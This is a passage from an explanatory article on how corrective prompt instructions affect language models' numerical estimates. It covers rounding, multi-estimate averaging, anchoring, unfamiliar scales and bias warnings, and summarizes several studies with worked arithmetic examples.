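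Software could also use a fresh random number to pick the answer itself, which is one of the fixes Ansari recommends. This works even when the choice is part of something longer, such as an exam question. The software can draw the letter first, and the prompt can then include the instruction "make C the correct answer".

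## What do corrective instructions make worse?

A corrective instruction can affect the model's whole answer, because everything the model writes depends on the whole prompt, whereas software can draw a random number without changing the rest of the answer. The instruction can introduce a new error in the number, damage other parts of the answer, or remove something that made the old habit useful. For example, GPT-5.2 rounded less on a scale from 3 to 38 but gave some numbers outside that range.

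### Asking for five estimates instead of one

If a model answers 70 when 68 or 72 would be just as reasonable, one remedy is to ask for several estimates and average them. Averaging a person's repeated guesses can improve accuracy. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested the idea in more than 32,000 calls to language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

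One prompt described Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide to birds. The question was how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver and belong to a birdwatching club. In the direct format, which requires a single number, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2 percent. In the multi-estimate format, it had to give five estimates, with weights that added up to 1.

| Estimate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
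|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Multiplying each estimate by its weight and adding the results gives 1.925 percent, which looks much more precise than 2 percent but differs from it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The weighted average can be unrounded even when every estimate is round. For example, estimates of 60, 70 and 80 with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 average 71. The format would therefore lower a model's rounding index even if its estimates were no better. Jhang measured accuracy but did not measure rounding.

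That requires problems with known answers, such as those in which the model has to combine a base rate with new evidence. Suppose 10 percent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but also gives a positive result for 10 percent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 90 of the 100 with the disease test positive, and so do 90 of the 900 without it. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 50 percent chance of having the disease. This is the Bayesian answer, the one that follows from the rules of probability.

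In the other kind, the model has to combine the rates of two groups. If 60 percent of people are in a group with a 55 percent success rate and the rest are in one with a 25 percent rate, the overall success rate is 43 percent. Some prompts gave the success rates and others gave the matching failure rates, which shouldn't change the answer.

The table shows the average results for four models with four kinds of prompt. All figures are in percentage points, and lower is better.

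| Measure | One estimate | Arithmetic steps first | Several estimates | Several estimates with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on base-rate problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error on two-group problems | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between success and failure wordings | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights made all three measures worse, by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. The models must have written worse estimates when they also had to write weights, because when Jhang averaged the estimates in those same replies equally, the results changed by less than 0.07 points. A developer who compared only the weighted and equal averages of those replies would have missed this.

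Compared with asking for one estimate, the full format doubled the error on base-rate problems but reduced it on two-group problems by 5.76 points. That reduction came from one model, Gemma-4-26B, whose error fell by 31.5 points. The other three models' error rose by an average of 2.8 points.

### Instructions that suit one task but not another

The arithmetic prompt did best because it helped the models find the answer, whereas asking for several estimates only changed how they reported it. But a calculation method can make answers worse if it doesn't fit the problem. In an earlier, smaller experiment, Jhang had models write a starting estimate, then an adjustment for the evidence, then a final estimate, and told them not to copy percentages from the background information. These steps suit base-rate problems but not two-group problems, which need only a weighted average.

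On the two-group problems, GPT-4o-mini's error rose from 13.7 to 28.5 points and Qwen3-8B's from 13.0 to 29.8. The error of a larger model, Nemotron 3.5, fell from 14.9 to 10.2. Each figure comes from only 30 answers, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the steps and the ban on copying.

Asking for several estimates can also increase the error when the right answer is at the end of the scale. In another test, Jhang told the models what had happened in a short story and then asked how likely that outcome was. The answer should be 100 percent, so any spread among the estimates lowers their average. With five estimates, the error rose by 10.7 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b but fell by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

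Telling models to make their probabilities add up to 100 percent, though sensible, slightly increased their average error. For questions with three possible outcomes, Jhang either gave the models this instruction or let software rescale their answers afterwards. The average error was 8.67 points with the instruction and 7.40 without it. Leaving it out didn't clearly improve how often the models gave the highest probability to the right outcome.

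### When a number in the prompt pulls the answer

Corrective instructions often contain numbers, such as a sample answer or a range, and the model's reply can shift toward those numbers, an effect called anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the same effect in people in 1974, even when the numbers were plainly arbitrary.

Jhang measured anchoring with 50 factual questions. Each prompt mentioned a number that was either the true answer multiplied by 1.5 or the true answer divided by 1.5, and said that it came from an unrelated random number generator. If a river is 600 km long, the high number is 900 and the low one is 400. The anchoring index compares the resulting estimates:

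index = ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

If the model answers 600 both times, the index is 0. If it answers 900 when given 900 and 400 when given 400, the index is 1.

Asking for five estimates reduced Qwen3-8B's average index from 0.946 to 0.338. In the river example, the estimate after the high number would fall from about 2.2 times the estimate after the low number to about 1.3 times. But the same format raised gpt-oss-120b's index from 0.039 to 0.197, so the irrelevant number went from having almost no effect on that model's estimates to having a small one. Jhang reports these as descriptive averages, not confirmed effects.

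Models may be easiest to anchor when they are unsure. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong but moved toward them when they were unsure, even if their original answers were accurate. Models also tend to round when they are unsure, so a sample number in the prompt could have the most effect on the estimates that a developer most wants to make less round, though neither study tested this.

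Some warnings about anchoring do work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined models that saw an earlier score before marking an answer. In one set of 441 industry samples, when the prompt included a warning, the earlier score had an estimated effect of 0.00 points on GPT-4.1's accuracy, with a margin of about five points either way. The paper still recommends leaving irrelevant scores out of the prompt when possible.

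### A smaller scale can hide copying

Models sometimes answer a probability question by repeating a percentage from the prompt. Jhang tested whether an unfamiliar scale would prevent this by asking four models to answer on scales of 0 to 100, 0 to 13 and 0 to 15. When the problems used percentages, 31 percent of replies on the 0-to-100 scale repeated a number from the prompt, compared with about 1 percent on the shorter scales.

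But the models may have copied just as much in a different form. On a scale from 0 to 13, a model that copies "30 percent" would write 3.9, which doesn't match any text in the prompt. When Jhang converted the answers back to percentages and counted those close to a number in the prompt, the scale made no significant difference. In problems that used counts instead of percentages, the smallest count was 22, so no answer on either short scale could match a count exactly.

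The answers also became less accurate. The average error against the Bayesian answer was about 6.8 points higher than on the 0-to-100 scale for problems with percentages, and 8.2 to 11.5 points higher for problems with counts. The models may have made mistakes when converting to the unfamiliar scale, but Jhang didn't isolate the cause.

In an earlier pilot, by contrast, Qwen3-8B had a lower error on the 0-to-13 scale (21.4 points) than on the 0-to-100 scale (32.9 points). The pilot had only 32 answers per scale for each model. A developer who relied on it might have adopted the 0-to-13 scale, which made most models worse.

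### Warnings about biased judgement

Corrective instructions can also do harm beyond the way a model writes a number. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 judgement biases in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. It presented each question with and without a detail that might bias the answer, such as a competitor's recent failure. The corrective instruction told the model to think carefully, use only objective facts and consider every option fairly.

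The table shows average accuracy for five of the biases.

| Bias | Meaning | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Overestimating one's influence over events | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| Framing effect | Answering differently when the same facts have different wording | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Mental accounting | Treating money differently depending on its source or purpose | 33.4% | 16.8% |
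| Disposition effect | Selling investments that have gained and keeping those that have lost | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Giving too much weight to immediate rewards | 42.8% | 21.8% |

Across all the judgement biases, the instruction reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. It reduced accuracy by 21.0 points for hyperbolic discounting but improved it by 7.7 points for the illusion of control. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction may interfere with useful rules of thumb.

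Part of the fall may come from how the answers were scored. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one the model gave without the biasing detail. If the instruction made a model more cautious, its answers would stop matching even when the detail no longer affected them.

A different instruction seemed to reduce another bias, the tendency to choose whichever option comes first. A measure of how little position affects the choice improved by 40.5 points. But in Huang and colleagues' example, the corrected prompt also changed the order of the options, so the instruction may not have caused all of the improvement.

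They also tried to reduce bias by changing the models' internal values, and checked the effect on 25 unrelated benchmarks. The bias scores fell by 26 to 32 percent. Llama's benchmark results barely changed, but the correction for judgement biases lowered Qwen's by an average of 19 points. A developer who measured only the bias would have missed that drop.

Asking a model to check its own work can also make its answers worse overall. *Self-Debias* (2026), which covers social bias and reasoning, reports that Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell by 9.5 points when the researchers prompted it to correct itself. Self-correction helped only after they had trained the model to do it.

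### A short reminder or a detailed explanation?

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared short and detailed corrective instructions for economic decisions. One of their examples starts with a gift of $1,000 and a choice between a certain extra $500 and an even chance of an extra $1,000. Another starts with a gift of $2,000 and a choice between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both offer the same final amounts, either a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. But most people take the certain option in the first case and gamble in the second.

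Across twelve models, adding one sentence that asked the model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percent for questions about preferences and 3.3 percent for questions about beliefs.

The researchers then tried more detailed prompts on three of the preference questions. Giving the models a four-step procedure for calculating the best choice didn't help. Summarizing the mistakes people make and telling the models to avoid them reduced rational answers by about 29 percent and made the models' choices more like people's.

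Bini and colleagues blame information overload. Describing the mistakes may also have made them more likely, just as Rana found that banning a word sometimes makes it more probable. The failure of the four steps is easier to explain. They required a utility function, a formula for how much each amount of money is worth to the investor, but didn't specify which one. Jhang's arithmetic problems didn't leave the model to choose a formula.

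Giving models more facts didn't always help either. Bini and colleagues showed three large models a chart of past values and asked them to predict the next one. The forecasts were close to rational when the prompt described the series only as a stable random process, but when the prompt gave the form of the equation behind the series, the models overestimated how much each value depended on the one before.

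These studies tested biases of judgement, not rounding, and most of the models in the last two date from 2024 or earlier. *CogBias* couldn't have detected rounding on its judgement questions, because the only possible answers were multiples of 10 percent. An instruction about rounding affects how a model expresses an estimate more than how it weighs evidence, so there is no reason to expect losses of 20 points. There may still be some risk, because the forecasting prompt that discouraged round numbers also raised the average forecast by 2.6 points. The studies are most useful as a guide to testing. An average can hide opposite effects on different questions, and a correction that works for one task or model may harm another.

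### What a round number tells the reader

Removing rounding can also make answers worse even when it works perfectly, because people take a round number as a sign that the estimate is approximate. Calling 52 "about 50" is usually acceptable, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* explains, but calling 50 "52" can mislead. If a model can't distinguish 68 from 72, an answer of 71.3 hides that imprecision from the reader.

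In some tasks, roundness also helps identify wrong answers. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026), which tested models on lists of items, reports that multiples of 10 made up more than half of every model's wrong answers, and close to 100 percent for some models.

A round number could be a useful warning that an answer is wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gets 100 questions right and 100 wrong, and that 10 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones are multiples of 10. A multiple of 10 is then wrong 86 percent of the time (60 out of 70), while any other answer is wrong 31 percent of the time (40 out of 130). If an instruction stopped the model from rounding without improving its answers, the user would lose this warning sign. The sign works only when correct answers are usually not round, and it doesn't help with forecasts if the model rounds all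 of them.

Readers may also find round numbers easier to use. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) showed 1,047 people three short news stories containing six important numbers. Some read that a university system had accepted 28,752 of 41,282 transfer applicants, while others read that it had accepted 30,000 of 40,000. Everyone then had to recall the numbers and use them to estimate something new, such as the percentage accepted.

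An answer counted as approximately correct if it was within 10 percent of the value based on the *precise* numbers. This put readers of the rounded stories at a disadvantage, because even perfect recall would lead them to an acceptance rate of 75 percent instead of the precise 69.65 percent.

Readers who saw round numbers still did better than those who saw precise ones. They recalled the numbers approximately correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the other group. When they used the numbers to calculate new estimates, they were approximately correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent.

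In the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used human-written news and rounded numbers of four to six digits to a single leading digit, choosing numbers that this changed by less than 10 percent. Rounding 71 percent to 70 reduces what readers must remember by much less, so the benefit is probably smaller. Too much rounding can also put readers off. In a separate survey, people generally accepted two or three leading digits in large numbers written with words such as "million", as in 5.3 million.

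A round number can make an exact measurement look like a guess. Nguyen and colleagues recount that surveyors who measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet reported 29,002 so that people wouldn't think they had rounded it. They also cite studies in which people avoided round numbers when guessing a winning lottery ticket, much as tuned models do when choosing random numbers.

### One best answer or a varied sample?

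Instructions that make a model vary its answers can also stop it from giving every user its best answer. A comment on the 2022 post about mode collapse argued that an assistant should always give its best answer rather than a sample of possible answers. If it thinks a claim has an 80 percent chance of being true, it should tell every user "probably" instead of telling 80 percent of them "yes" and the rest "no".

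When only one reply can be right, varying replies to match the odds lowers accuracy. If "yes" is correct for 80 percent of questions, a model that always says "yes" would be right 80 percent of the time. A model that says "yes" at random 80 percent of the time would be right 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Similarly, if 70 is a model's best estimate, giving 60 to one user and 80 to another would make the answers look less repetitive but add error without adding information.

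The same commenter acknowledged that variety is sometimes useful, such as when a user wants to choose from several drafts. The commenter also doubted that the model was good enough to say "probably", and expected it to say "yes" every time. Repeating "yes" would lose the uncertainty, which varied answers at least preserve over many replies.

The argument doesn't extend to a raffle, where no single number is best. Ordinary training on human ratings works poorly here, as the discussion of the post also pointed out. Each rating scores a single reply, so ratings can't reward a model for spreading its answers evenly. But an instruction such as "vary your numbers" is a poor fix if the same prompt also asks for estimates, because it could make the estimates less accurate.

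### False precision and lost detail

Rounding is most justified when a person will read the number and only its approximate size matters, and least justified when the number will be used in another calculation. Suppose a plan has three independent steps, each with a 77 percent chance of success. The chance that all three succeed is 0.77³, or about 46 percent. If a model first rounds each step to 75 percent, the result is about 42 percent, so a two-point error in each step produces an error of about 3.5 points in the result.

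*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, requires full precision in the intermediate steps and rounding only in the final figures. It makes exceptions for quantities that come in whole units, such as staff numbers, and where a contract or the instructions call for rounding. A spreadsheet can also display a rounded number while storing the exact one.

A model doesn't always have an exact estimate to give. If an essay gets marks from 66 to 75 across repeated calls, the difference between a 70 and a 71 from single calls means very little. Averaging several separate calls may give a more precise mark that helps rank the essays. The teacher can then use the average for ranking and show the student a rounded mark.
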